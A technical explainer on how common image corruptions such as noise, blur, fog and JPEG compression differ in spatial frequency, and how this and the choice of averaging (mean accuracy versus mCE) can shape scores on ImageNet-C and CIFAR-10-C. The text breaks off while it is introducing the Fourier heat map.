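# The frequency content of common image corruptions and how it can mislead robustness benchmarks

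## Image frequencies, corruption benchmarks and their scores

An image corruption is an algorithmic change to a picture, such as noise, blur or fog, that leaves its correct label unchanged. Researchers use corruptions to measure the robustness of image classifiers, which are programs that assign pictures to categories such as "frog" or "truck". They run a classifier on thousands of corrupted pictures and average the results into a score. Corruptions differ in spatial frequency, meaning how quickly brightness varies across an image. Fog adds a smooth haze, which is a low-frequency change, while noise alters each pixel independently and adds fine grain. A classifier can be robust to changes at some frequencies and fragile at others, so its score depends partly on which corruptions the benchmark's designers chose and how they averaged the results.

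The way a benchmark averages results across corruptions can change whether a training method appears to improve robustness. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the training images carry small alterations computed to fool the model. On CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted small photographs, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened the mean corruption error (mCE), a score on which lower is better, from 100 to 108. Both scores come from the same set of predictions, but they weight the corruptions differently, and the corruptions differ in frequency.

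### An image as a sum of waves

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of brightness, each with its own frequency and direction. For a greyscale image $f$ that is $N_x$ pixels wide and $N_y$ pixels high, MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the formula

$$F(k_x,k_y)=\frac{1}{N_xN_y}\sum_{n_x=0}^{N_x-1}\sum_{n_y=0}^{N_y-1}f(n_x,n_y)\,e^{-j2\pi\left(k_xn_x/N_x+k_yn_y/N_y\right)}$$

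where $j$ is the square root of −1. In words: take a wave with $k_x$ cycles across the image and $k_y$ cycles down it, multiply the image by that wave pixel by pixel, and average the products. A large result means that the image's brightness varies in step with the wave. There are as many coefficients $F(k_x,k_y)$ as there are pixels, and together they hold exactly the same information.

Consider a picture of four by four pixels in which every row reads 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The coefficient $F(0,0)$ is the average brightness, 0.55. This is the zero-frequency term. The wave with one cycle across the picture gives $F(1,0)=(0.9-0.3)/4=0.15$, because the two pixels of 0.5 cancel. The wave that alternates from one pixel to the next gives $F(2,0)=(0.9-0.5+0.3-0.5)/4=0.05$. $F(3,0)$ is 0.15 again: on a grid this coarse, three cycles across take the same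 pixel values as one cycle running the other way, so $F(1,0)$ and $F(3,0)$ are two halves of a single wave. The other twelve coefficients are zero, since nothing changes from row to row. Each row is therefore

$$0.55+0.30\cos(\pi n_x/2)+0.05\cos(\pi n_x)$$

and putting in $n_x=0,1,2,3$ returns the four pixel values.

Each coefficient is generally a complex number. Its size is the amplitude, the square of its size is the power, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the crests of the wave fall. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, so that each row reads 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, the amplitudes stay the same and only phases change. In an example on the University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Fourier Transform*, a photograph rebuilt from its amplitudes alone is unrecognisable. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) note in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*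 that phase retains most of an image's high-level meaning. An amplitude plot shows how much of each wave an image contains, but not where the objects are.

The powers in the example add up to 0.35, which is also the average of the squared pixel values. This equality holds for every image (Parseval's theorem), so an image's energy can be divided into shares that lie in different bands, or ranges of frequencies. Leaving out the zero-frequency term, the slow wave in the example has about 95% of the energy and the pixel-to-pixel alternation has about 5%.

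The MIT slides include two extreme examples of spectra. A uniformly grey image has only a zero-frequency term, while an image with a single bright pixel on black has the same amplitude at every frequency. The finest wave a pixel grid can hold alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image can hold at most 16 cycles across its width. Plots of a spectrum usually put zero frequency in the middle and high frequencies towards the edges.

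### Natural images and the meaning of "high frequency"

Photographs have most of their amplitude at low frequencies, and amplitude falls regularly as frequency rises. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs of scenes in England and Greece with no buildings or roads. Amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency, so power fell roughly as $1/f^2$. By this rule, a wave with 16 cycles across a picture has 1/16 of the amplitude and 1/256 of the power of a one-cycle wave.

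Field also gave a reason to expect this. Suppose the statistics of a scene do not depend on how far away the viewer stands. Then every doubling of frequency should contain the same energy, since stepping back only moves the energy to higher frequencies. The number of waves at frequency $f$, counting all directions, grows in proportion to $2\pi f$, so with power $k/f^2$ the energy between $f$ and $2f$ is

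$$\int_f^{2f}\frac{k}{u^2}\,2\pi u\,du=2\pi k\ln 2$$

which does not depend on $f$. Six photographs are a small sample, and Field warned that some scenes, such as a field of grass or the night sky, do not follow the rule.

Later measurements broadly agree. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) describes the power law as remarkably robust across sets of natural images. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) gives power exponents of about 2, with slight variation between images and between natural and man-made scenes. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports 2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for patches of a single photograph. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) reports a somewhat steeper falloff, with amplitude exponents between 0.8 and 1.5, most often about 1.2, which corresponds to a power exponent of 2.4. The power law describes an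 average over scenes, and individual photographs may depart from it.

Robustness papers are inconsistent about whether the exponent 2 applies to amplitude or power. Sun and colleagues, for example, apply it to the amplitude spectrum. Taken literally, that would make power fall as $1/f^4$, and the 16-cycle wave would have 1/65,536 of the power of the one-cycle wave. Field's convention, with an exponent of about 1 for amplitude and about 2 for power, is the one to keep.

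Because of this decline, "high-frequency corruption" is a relative term. Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to each pixel, has on average the same amplitude at every frequency, while a photograph's amplitude falls as frequency rises. If the noise matches the photograph at one cycle across the image, it is sixteen times as strong as the photograph at 16 cycles, so it hides fine detail but leaves gradual shading visible. Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" relative to natural images, and in that sense Gaussian noise is a high-frequency corruption even though its spectrum is flat.

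Researchers separate the bands with filters. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and removes the rest, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. To apply a low-pass filter with bandwidth $B$, Yin and colleagues lay out the spectrum with the lowest frequency in the middle, keep a $B$ by $B$ square of coefficients around it, set the others to zero and transform back to pixels. With $B=3$, this filter removes the pixel-to-pixel alternation from the four-by-four picture and turns each row into 0.85, 0.55, 0.25, 0.55, which is slightly smoother than the original.

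Their high-pass filter works in the same way, but its square is centered on the highest frequency, so a wave survives only if it varies fast enough both across and down the image. The four-by-four picture would lose everything, including its finest alternation, because its rows are all alike. With the bandwidth of 27 that Yin and colleagues use to measure corruptions on CIFAR-10 images, the filter keeps 729 of 1,024 coefficients but discards the finest purely vertical and purely horizontal stripes. No agreed frequency separates "low" from "high", so a figure for high-frequency energy means little unless the filter is specified.

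### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C came about

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the two standard benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels square and fall into ten categories. The 15 types belong to four families, each of which has one extra type that is not counted in the main score.

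| Family | Main corruptions | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturate |

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, can result from bit errors. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Elastic transformation stretches or contracts small regions of the image, and pixelation comes from enlarging a low-resolution picture. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within each type, so that the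 fog, for example, differs from image to image. The severities range from barely visible to nearly destructive.

The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the spectrum of an image with Gaussian noise also reflects a little JPEG compression. Yin and colleagues avoided this in their ImageNet experiments by generating the corruptions in memory, though software problems left them with 12 of the 15 types. Their version of CIFAR-10-C has 15 types, but it includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of the standard version's Gaussian noise and frost. The averages of 77% and 81% are therefore not strictly comparable with scores on the standard list.

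Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common yardstick that would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". They also wanted to measure how well classifiers cope with corruptions that are new to them, so they discouraged training on the benchmark's own corruptions and asked researchers who did so to state it clearly. The four extra corruption types let researchers tune a method without using the main fifteen. Training with other distortions is allowed, and they give uniform noise as an example. This is generous, since uniform noise is very similar to the Gaussian noise in the test.

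Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that progress on their benchmark should "indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". This argument depends heavily on the corruptions being diverse. They chose corruptions that they considered common in natural images and organised them by cause. Corruptions with different causes can still change similar frequencies, and nothing in the benchmark's construction ensures an even spread over the spectrum.

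### Two scores from the same errors

Let $E_{k,s}(m)$ be the error rate of a model $m$ on corruption type $k$ at severity $s$, with $K$ types and $S$ severities. In the standard benchmarks $K=15$ and $S=5$. Mean corruption accuracy is the plain average:

$$\text{mean corruption accuracy}=1-\frac{1}{KS}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S}E_{k,s}(m)$$

The mCE compares the model with a baseline model $m_0$, one corruption type at a time, and then averages the ratios:

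$$\text{mCE}=\frac{100}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{S}E_{k,s}(m)}{\sum_{s=1}^{S}E_{k,s}(m_0)}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the baseline for ImageNet-C, so it scores 100 by construction. They divided models' errors by AlexNet's because some corruption types are harder than others. AlexNet's average error, for example, is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise.

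Yin and colleagues used their own naturally trained network as the baseline on CIFAR-10-C. On impulse noise, the baseline's average error was 45.7% and the adversarially trained network's was 31.2%, a ratio of 0.68. Averaging this ratio over all fifteen corruptions and multiplying by 100 gives the mCE of 108 in the opening case. An mCE with this baseline cannot be compared with one measured against AlexNet, even when the numbers are similar.

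The choice of baseline can change how the mCE ranks models. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", including one that is wrong on every image. With that baseline, the mCE is the average error. In the results of Yin and colleagues, adversarial training has a lower mCE than natural training with that baseline, but a higher one with the baseline that Yin and colleagues chose.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing and so measures how much corruption raises the model's error. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its clean error is also much lower (23.9% against 43.5%), and corruption raises its error slightly more by the relative measure.

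Hendrycks and Dietterich set out to estimate corruption robustness, which they define as expected accuracy over a distribution of corruptions that approximates how often each occurs in the real world. All of these scores differ from this quantity because the benchmark does not include those frequencies. Mean corruption accuracy weights fog and JPEG compression equally, and the mCE weights their error ratios equally, however often a deployed system would encounter either.

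### Training methods

Most experiments use natural training as the baseline, which means training on clean images with at most routine changes such as flips and crops. Gaussian augmentation adds independent random noise to every pixel of the training images. Yin and colleagues drew a new noise level at each training step, up to a standard deviation of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial training also perturbs the training images, but it uses an algorithm to search for the small perturbation most likely to make the current model make a mistake.

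AutoAugment applies a mixture of image transformations that its designers found by reinforcement learning and tuned for accuracy on clean images. Because the mixture includes brightness and contrast changes, which are also in the benchmark, Yin and colleagues removed those two before testing it. As Sun and colleagues describe it, AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of each image, using only AutoAugment operations that do not overlap with ImageNet-C. It also adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between versions of the same image.

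## Which frequencies each corruption changes

To find which frequencies a corruption changes, researchers subtract the clean image from the corrupted one and take the Fourier transform of what is left. Write $X$ for the clean image, $C(X)$ for the corrupted image and $D=C(X)-X$ for the difference image. The transform of a difference is the difference of the transforms, so

$$F_D(k_x,k_y)=F_{C(X)}(k_x,k_y)-F_X(k_x,k_y)$$

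For the simpler corruptions, a short calculation on an idealised photograph, whose amplitude falls exactly as $1/f$, gives the shape of $F_D$. Real photographs only approximate this, so the numbers below show the pattern and are not measurements of the benchmark.

### Noise

For Gaussian noise, the difference image is the noise itself. Let the image have $M$ pixels and let the noise at pixel $n$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma_n^2$. Squaring the Fourier sum gives products of pairs of pixels. Products of two different pixels average to zero because the noise values are independent, and in the remaining terms the wave factor has size 1 and drops out. The expected power is

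$$\mathbb{E}\,|F_D(k_x,k_y)|^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{n}\sigma_n^2$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $k_x$ or $k_y$, so the spectrum is flat. It equals $\sigma^2/M$ for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ everywhere. Shot noise is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones, but it is independent from pixel to pixel, so the same formula applies and its spectrum is flat too.

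Impulse noise is slightly different because its average effect depends on a pixel's brightness. Suppose each pixel has a probability $p$ of turning black (0) or white (1), with equal chances of either. The average replacement value is 0.5, so a pixel of brightness $x$ changes by $p(0.5-x)$ on average. This makes dark pixels lighter and light pixels darker, like a small loss of contrast. The difference image therefore consists of a part with a flat spectrum plus a faint copy of the photograph with $p$ times the original amplitude. If 5% of pixels change, the copy has only 0.25% of the photograph's power, and the flat part dominates at all but perhaps the very lowest frequencies.

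All three results assume that pixel values have no upper or lower limit. In practice, software clips them to the range from 0 to 1, which cuts off some of the noise in very dark and very bright areas. The remaining noise no longer averages to zero, so strong noise also slightly shifts the brightness of those areas. This shift follows the layout of the areas, so it changes low frequencies.

Noise with a flat spectrum has most of its energy at high frequencies, because an image contains more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones. On a 32-pixel-wide image, about 75% of the noise energy between 1 and 16 cycles per image width lies between 8 and 16 cycles, and about 6% lies between 1 and 4.

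### Contrast, brightness and fog

A loss of contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness $m$. If the remaining contrast is $c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, then

$$C(X)=m+c(X-m),\qquad D=-(1-c)(X-m)$$

The difference spectrum is a scaled copy of the photograph's spectrum, $F_D=-(1-c)F_X$, except at zero frequency, where it is zero. Every frequency loses the same proportion of its amplitude, so low frequencies, which start with the largest amplitudes, lose the most in absolute terms. When amplitude is proportional to $1/f$, each octave has the same energy, so half of the change's energy between 1 and 16 cycles lies below 4 cycles.

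The four-by-four picture from the previous section, in which each row is 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, is an example of this. Halving its contrast changes each row to 0.725, 0.525, 0.425, 0.525. The coefficient of the slow wave falls from 0.15 to 0.075, and that of the pixel-to-pixel alternation falls from 0.05 to 0.025. The slow wave has 95% of the energy in both the original picture and the difference image.

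A uniform change in brightness adds the same number $b$ to every pixel, so without clipping, $F_D$ equals $b$ at zero frequency and is zero everywhere else. When a photograph gets brighter, clipping prevents nearly white pixels from rising by the full amount, so the difference image has darker patches where the photograph had highlights. These patches add frequencies above zero, most of them low if the highlights are large.

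Fog combines a loss of contrast with an added pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich drew the pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, which computer graphics also uses for clouds and landscapes. The algorithm starts with random values on a coarse grid. It fills in the points between them with the average of their neighbours plus a random offset, and then repeats this on finer and finer grids with smaller and smaller offsets. A simple model of the result is

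$$C(X)=r(X+aG),\qquad D=-(1-r)X+raG$$

where $G$ is the random pattern, $a$ is its strength and $r<1$ rescales the sum so that it stays within the range of valid brightness. The pattern is independent of the photograph, so above zero frequency the expected power is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|F_D|^2=(1-r)^2|F_X|^2+r^2a^2\,\mathbb{E}\,|F_G|^2$$

The lost contrast and the fog pattern both have lower amplitude at higher frequencies. If the offsets halve at each step, the pattern's amplitude falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so its 16-cycle waves have about 1/256 of the amplitude of its one-cycle wave, compared with 1/16 for the photograph. Most of the fine detail in the difference image would then come from the lost contrast rather than the fog pattern.

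Frost and snow can't be described by such short formulas. Ice crystals and snowflakes add some fine detail with their sharp edges, but they also cover or whiten large areas of the picture.

### Blur

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. If the weights are the same everywhere in the picture, this multiplies each wave by a number $H(f)$ that is 1 at zero frequency and generally falls as frequency rises. Then

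$$F_{C(X)}=H(f)\,F_X,\qquad F_D=-(1-H(f))\,F_X$$

A Gaussian blur has $H(f)=e^{-f^2/2s^2}$, where $s$ sets how far up the spectrum the image survives. For an image $W$ pixels wide and a blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, $s=W/(2\pi\sigma)$. With photograph amplitude $1/f$, the size of the difference is

$$|F_D(f)|\propto\frac{1-e^{-f^2/2s^2}}{f}$$

The difference is close to $f/(2s^2)$ at low frequencies, which rises with frequency because the blur barely affects slow waves. At high frequencies it is close to $1/f$, which falls because the blur has removed the fine waves completely and the photograph contained little of them. The peak is where the derivative is zero. With $u=f/s$, this gives $(1+u^2)e^{-u^2/2}=1$, so $u\approx1.59$. A one-pixel blur on a 32-pixel image has $s\approx5.1$, so the difference peaks at about 8 cycles, halfway up the range.

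The same calculation in terms of energy gives a different impression. There are more waves at higher frequencies, and when they are counted together the energy per octave is proportional to $(1-H)^2$. This keeps rising with frequency and then levels off. Blur therefore has its largest individual coefficients in the middle of the spectrum but most of its energy at the top:

| Change to an idealised 32-pixel image | 1–4 cycles | 4–8 cycles | 8–16 cycles |
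|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of contrast | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 2 pixels | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 1 pixel | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| Independent noise | 6% | 19% | 75% |

The one-pixel blur and the noise have almost the same distribution of energy across frequencies, but the blur removes detail while the noise adds it, and models can respond to them quite differently. The squared difference spectrum does not show whether detail was removed or added, because squaring discards the minus sign in $-(1-H)F_X$.

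The benchmark includes some non-Gaussian blurs. Defocus blur averages over a disc. Motion blur averages along a line, so it removes fine stripes perpendicular to the motion and leaves stripes parallel to it unchanged. Zoom blur mixes magnified copies of the picture, so it is weak at the centre and strong at the edges, and no single $H(f)$ describes it.

Frosted glass blur departs furthest from the formula because it scrambles fine detail as well as smoothing it. The copy of the corruption code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library, repeatedly swaps pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and then applies a Gaussian blur. The swaps produce an effect similar to noise, which the blur partly smooths away.

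### Pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion

Pixelation sets every pixel in a $b$ by $b$ block to the block's average value. With $b = 2$, each row of the four-by-four picture becomes 0.7, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, turning the slope into a step.

In the spectrum, this has two effects. Averaging removes fine detail, much as a blur does. Keeping only one value per block also creates copies of the remaining spectrum around the block frequency, $W/b$ cycles, and its multiples. These copies are the edges of the blocks. Averaging over a block multiplies a wave that runs straight across the picture by

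$$B(f)=\frac{\sin(\pi bf/W)}{b\,\sin(\pi f/W)}$$

and repeating the average over the whole block multiplies it by the same factor again, evaluated at the frequency where the wave ends up. A slow wave of frequency $f$ therefore keeps $B(f)^2$ of its amplitude and produces a copy at $W/b-f$ with a fraction $B(f)B(W/b-f)$ of the original. With amplitude $1/f$ and two-pixel blocks, the copies of slow waves are about 1.6 times as strong as the photograph's own detail near the block frequency. With four-pixel blocks they are about 1.1 times as strong. Pixelation thus removes natural fine detail and puts block edges of similar strength in its place.

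JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, writes each block as a sum of cosine waves and rounds the coefficients to multiples of a step size $q$. A coefficient smaller than $q/2$ becomes zero, and the picture loses that wave. If a coefficient is much larger than $q$, the rounding error lies anywhere between $-q/2$ and $q/2$, with a mean square of about $q^2/12$. Plotted against frequency, the error forms a broad hump. It grows at first because JPEG normally uses larger steps for finer waves, then shrinks once the photograph's coefficients fall below half a step, because the error can then be no larger than the coefficients.

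JPEG rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks may no longer match at their borders. These mismatches repeat every eight pixels and add energy at multiples of $W/8$ cycles. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that JPEG also compresses colour more heavily than brightness. The spectrum of JPEG corruption can therefore differ between colour and brightness.

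Elastic distortion moves small regions of the image by varying amounts. Its effect is easiest to see for a plain shift of $u$ pixels. Although a shift alters only the phases, the difference image is far from empty:

$$|F_D|=2\left|\sin\frac{\pi fu}{W}\right||F_X|$$

where $f$ is the number of cycles in the direction of the shift. Moving the four-by-four picture one pixel to the right gives difference coefficients of 0.21 for the slow wave and 0.10 for the alternation, both larger than in the picture itself (0.15 and 0.05). For slow waves the sine grows in proportion to $f$, which cancels the $1/f$ fall of the photograph. The difference is therefore roughly level over a wide range and belongs to no single band. Elastic distortion applies many such shifts at once, each to its own part of the image.

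### Measured spectra

Yin and colleagues measured the difference spectra of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 3. For each wave, they averaged the amplitude over all the validation images:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|F_{C(X)-X}(k_x,k_y)\big|$$

The results match the calculations for the clearest cases. Additive noise extends evenly to the highest frequencies, while fog and contrast are concentrated at the lowest frequencies, near the centre of the plot. In the results, many of the blurs also have a relatively large share of their energy at high frequencies.

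Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, made the same kind of plot for ImageNet-C, using 5,000 images per corruption at severity 1. Noise and blur were stronger away from the centre than fog, frost, brightness and contrast. They caution that ImageNet-C's JPEG compression may add artefacts to the plots. This probably matters most for mild brightness changes, because their true difference image has almost no fine detail to mask the artefacts. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its images come as numerical arrays, according to the data page by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*.

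Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, averaged the power of the difference images instead of the amplitude. Power is the square of amplitude, so their average gives more weight to the images that a corruption changes most. Their plots show all 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, arranged roughly from low to high frequency. Brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow are at the low end, and the three kinds of noise are at the high end.

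The scale of the plot also affects which frequencies a corruption appears to change. Şirin and colleagues, who study classifiers for images such as tissue slides and fabrics, used the method of Yin and colleagues but plotted the logarithm of the amplitude. On a linear scale, fog's low-frequency peak is so strong that everything else looks like zero. On the logarithmic scale, a high-frequency part becomes visible, which agrees with the model above, where fog reduces the contrast of fine detail. Fog is still mainly a low-frequency corruption, because its high-frequency part is small compared with the peak.

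To reduce each plot to one number, Yin and colleagues defined the high-frequency energy fraction:

$$R=\frac{\lVert P(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Here $P$ is a high-pass filter, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. $R$ is the share of the difference image's energy that passes the filter. They computed $R$ with the square filter of bandwidth 27 and averaged it over all validation images and all five severities.

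On a 32-pixel image, this filter keeps every wave with at least three cycles across the picture and at least three down it. Three cycles is a low threshold for "high" frequency on a grid that reaches 16. Flat noise gives an expected fraction of $729/1024$, or 0.71. On the idealised photograph, a one-pixel Gaussian blur gives about 0.69 and a loss of contrast gives about 0.27. Real photographs whose amplitude falls more steeply with frequency would give lower figures for blur and contrast. The measure clearly separates noise from a loss of contrast but hardly separates it from a mild blur.

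Saikia and colleagues used the same ratio on ImageNet-C, with a circular filter of size 56. Flat noise on a 224-pixel image has an expected fraction of 0.80 if 56 is the radius of the circle of low frequencies that the filter removes, or 0.95 if it is the diameter. Readers can therefore use these fractions to rank corruptions within one study but not across the two.

### How studies sort the same corruptions

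Most papers summarize these spectra with labels such as "low" and "high". The table compares the labels from five studies. A dash means the comparison leaves out that study for that corruption.

| Corruption | Yin and colleagues | Saikia and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | Şirin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | High | High | High | High | – |
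| Blurs | High (many of them) | High | Mid | Mid | High (Gaussian blur) |
| Pixelation, JPEG compression | – | – | High | Mid | – |
| Elastic transformation | – | – | Mid | Mid | Mixed |
| Contrast, fog | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low (fog) |
| Brightness, frost | – | Low | Low | Low | – |
| Snow | – | – | Low | Low | – |

The studies agree that noise is high-frequency and that fog, contrast, brightness and frost are low-frequency. They disagree about seven of the 15 main types: the four blurs, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation. One study labels elastic transformation "mixed", and two label it "mid". A claim about "high-frequency corruptions" can therefore refer to quite different sets, depending on the study.

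Papers disagree about blur partly because they divide the spectrum into different numbers of bands. Yin and colleagues and Saikia and colleagues use an energy fraction that splits it into only low and high frequencies. With a threshold of three cycles in each direction, a difference that peaks at 8 cycles counts as high. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used three bands and looked at the power of individual waves. This clearly distinguishes blur, which peaks at middle frequencies, from noise, which is as strong at the highest frequencies as at the lowest.

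Researchers also disagree about what "high-frequency" should describe. Saikia and colleagues call blur high-frequency because it weakens edges and other fine features. On this view, removing detail counts in the same way as adding it. This reasonably describes what blur affects, but it can mislead a reader who takes "high-frequency corruption" to mean an image with extra fine detail, because a blurred image has less fine detail than the clean one.

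Sun and colleagues looked at something else again. They grouped the CIFAR-10-C corruptions by how similar the amplitude spectra of the corrupted images looked, without subtracting the clean images first. The relation between the two approaches is

$$|F_{C(X)}|^2=|F_X|^2+|F_D|^2+2\,\mathrm{Re}\!\left(\overline{F_X}\,F_D\right)$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate and Re the real part. For independent noise, the last term averages to zero, so the corrupted image has the photograph's power plus the noise power, and both methods show the noise. For blur, the last term is negative and outweighs $|F_D|^2$, which leaves $H^2|F_X|^2$. The spectrum of the corrupted image then looks like a narrower version of the clean one. For a plain shift, the terms cancel exactly and the spectrum does not change at all, however large the difference image is.

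Sun and colleagues put pixelation and JPEG compression in the high band because clean photographs have extremely little power at high frequencies, so even modest block edges stand out there. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use the difference image, where the same edges appear together with the detail that the corruption removed. The combined spectrum is weaker in the corners than that of noise, so they place both corruptions in the middle.

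Sun and colleagues' mid band is harder to defend as a measurement. They identified the high and low groups, then assigned the remaining corruptions, the blurs and elastic transformation, to the middle. If the label depended only on the corrupted image's energy, blur would be the lowest-frequency corruption, because it leaves mostly low frequencies. They also grouped corruptions by visual similarity, not by a numerical cutoff. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give no cutoff either, and describe their order as rough.

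The difference spectrum is the better starting point for describing what a corruption does to an image, because the photograph's own strong low frequencies do not obscure it. It should be accompanied by a note of whether the corruption adds or removes energy. Noise adds fine detail, blur removes it, and pixelation does both, but all three are labeled "high".

### Severity and image size

The frequencies a corruption affects can change with its severity, but a stronger loss of contrast makes the difference image larger without changing the shape of its spectrum, since the factor $1-c$ applies equally to every wave. The spectrum of Gaussian noise also stays flat as the noise gets stronger, apart from the effects of clipping.

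The change caused by blur shifts toward lower frequencies as the blur gets stronger. For an image $W$ pixels wide and a blur of width $\sigma$ pixels, the change peaks at about $1.59\,W/(2\pi\sigma)$ cycles, so doubling the blur width halves the peak frequency. On a 32-pixel image, a half-pixel blur peaks at about 16 cycles, near the limit of what the pixel grid can represent, while a two-pixel blur peaks at about 4. The share of the change's energy between 8 and 16 cycles falls from 75% for a one-pixel blur to 48% for a two-pixel blur. The same method can therefore consistently classify a mild blur as high-frequency and a severe one as mid-frequency.

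Pixelation behaves similarly, since larger blocks repeat at a lower frequency. Stronger JPEG compression uses larger rounding steps, which begin to remove lower frequencies too, although the block edges stay eight pixels apart. A spectrum plotted at severity 1, like those of Saikia and colleagues, may therefore differ from one plotted at severity 3, and Yin and colleagues' energy fraction averages over spectra with different shapes.

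Image size matters because some corruptions depend on the pixel grid and others on the whole picture. Independent noise extends to the highest frequency the grid can represent, which is 16 cycles across a 32-pixel image and 112 across a 224-pixel one. The change made by a one-pixel blur is largest at about 8 cycles on the small image and about 57 on the large one. JPEG block edges repeat 4 times across the small image and 28 times across the large one. A contrast change affects frequencies in the same proportions at every image size, and fog that covers half the picture remains a low-frequency change.

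Frequencies in cycles per image are hard to compare between CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C because their images differ in resolution. For noise and blur, cycles per pixel are easier to compare. The filter of Yin and colleagues begins at about 0.09 cycles per pixel in each direction, and that of Saikia and colleagues begins at 0.125 if 56 is a diameter or 0.25 if it is a radius. For objects and fog, cycles per image are more natural, because an object that fills the frame does so at any resolution.

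Shrinking an image reduces noise but leaves a loss of contrast unchanged. Şirin and colleagues point out that reducing resolution amounts to keeping only the lowest-frequency coefficients of the larger image. If someone shrinks a noisy 224-pixel photograph to 32 pixels by averaging blocks of seven by seven pixels, each new pixel is the mean of 49 noisy ones, so the standard deviation of the noise falls to one seventh.

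The benchmark's code also changes its settings with image size. In YAMLE's copy, the disc radius for defocus blur at severities 1, 2 and 3 is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 pixels for images up to 32 pixels wide, but 0.5, 1 and 1.5 pixels for images 64 pixels wide. At severity 3, the radius is larger for a 64-pixel image than for a 32-pixel one both in pixels and as a share of image width (2.3% compared with 1.6%).

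## Why training methods protect some frequencies and expose others

How much a corruption harms a classifier depends on which frequencies the corruption changes and which ones the classifier uses. Classifiers can recognise some photographs from low or high frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues showed this by training and testing models on severely filtered images from ImageNet, where random guessing among the 1,000 categories gives 0.1% accuracy. With only the lowest frequencies left, accuracy exceeded 30%, even though the images looked like blobs of colour. With only high frequencies left, it reached 50%, although people can barely see the remaining detail unless software boosts the contrast.

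A model trained on whole images can therefore use coarse shading, fine detail or both. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that predicts the label on clean images, even one that a corruption would destroy. In the same experiments, however, accuracy fell much faster when the filter removed low frequencies than when it removed high ones.

### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies a trained model is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time to the test images and record the errors. For each position $(i,j)$ in the spectrum, let $U_{i,j}$ be an image that contains only the wave at that position, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1. The altered test image is

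$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $v$ is the size, or norm, of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. They alter each colour channel independently. The model's error rate over many such images fills one cell of the map, and repeating the test for every wave fills the rest, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

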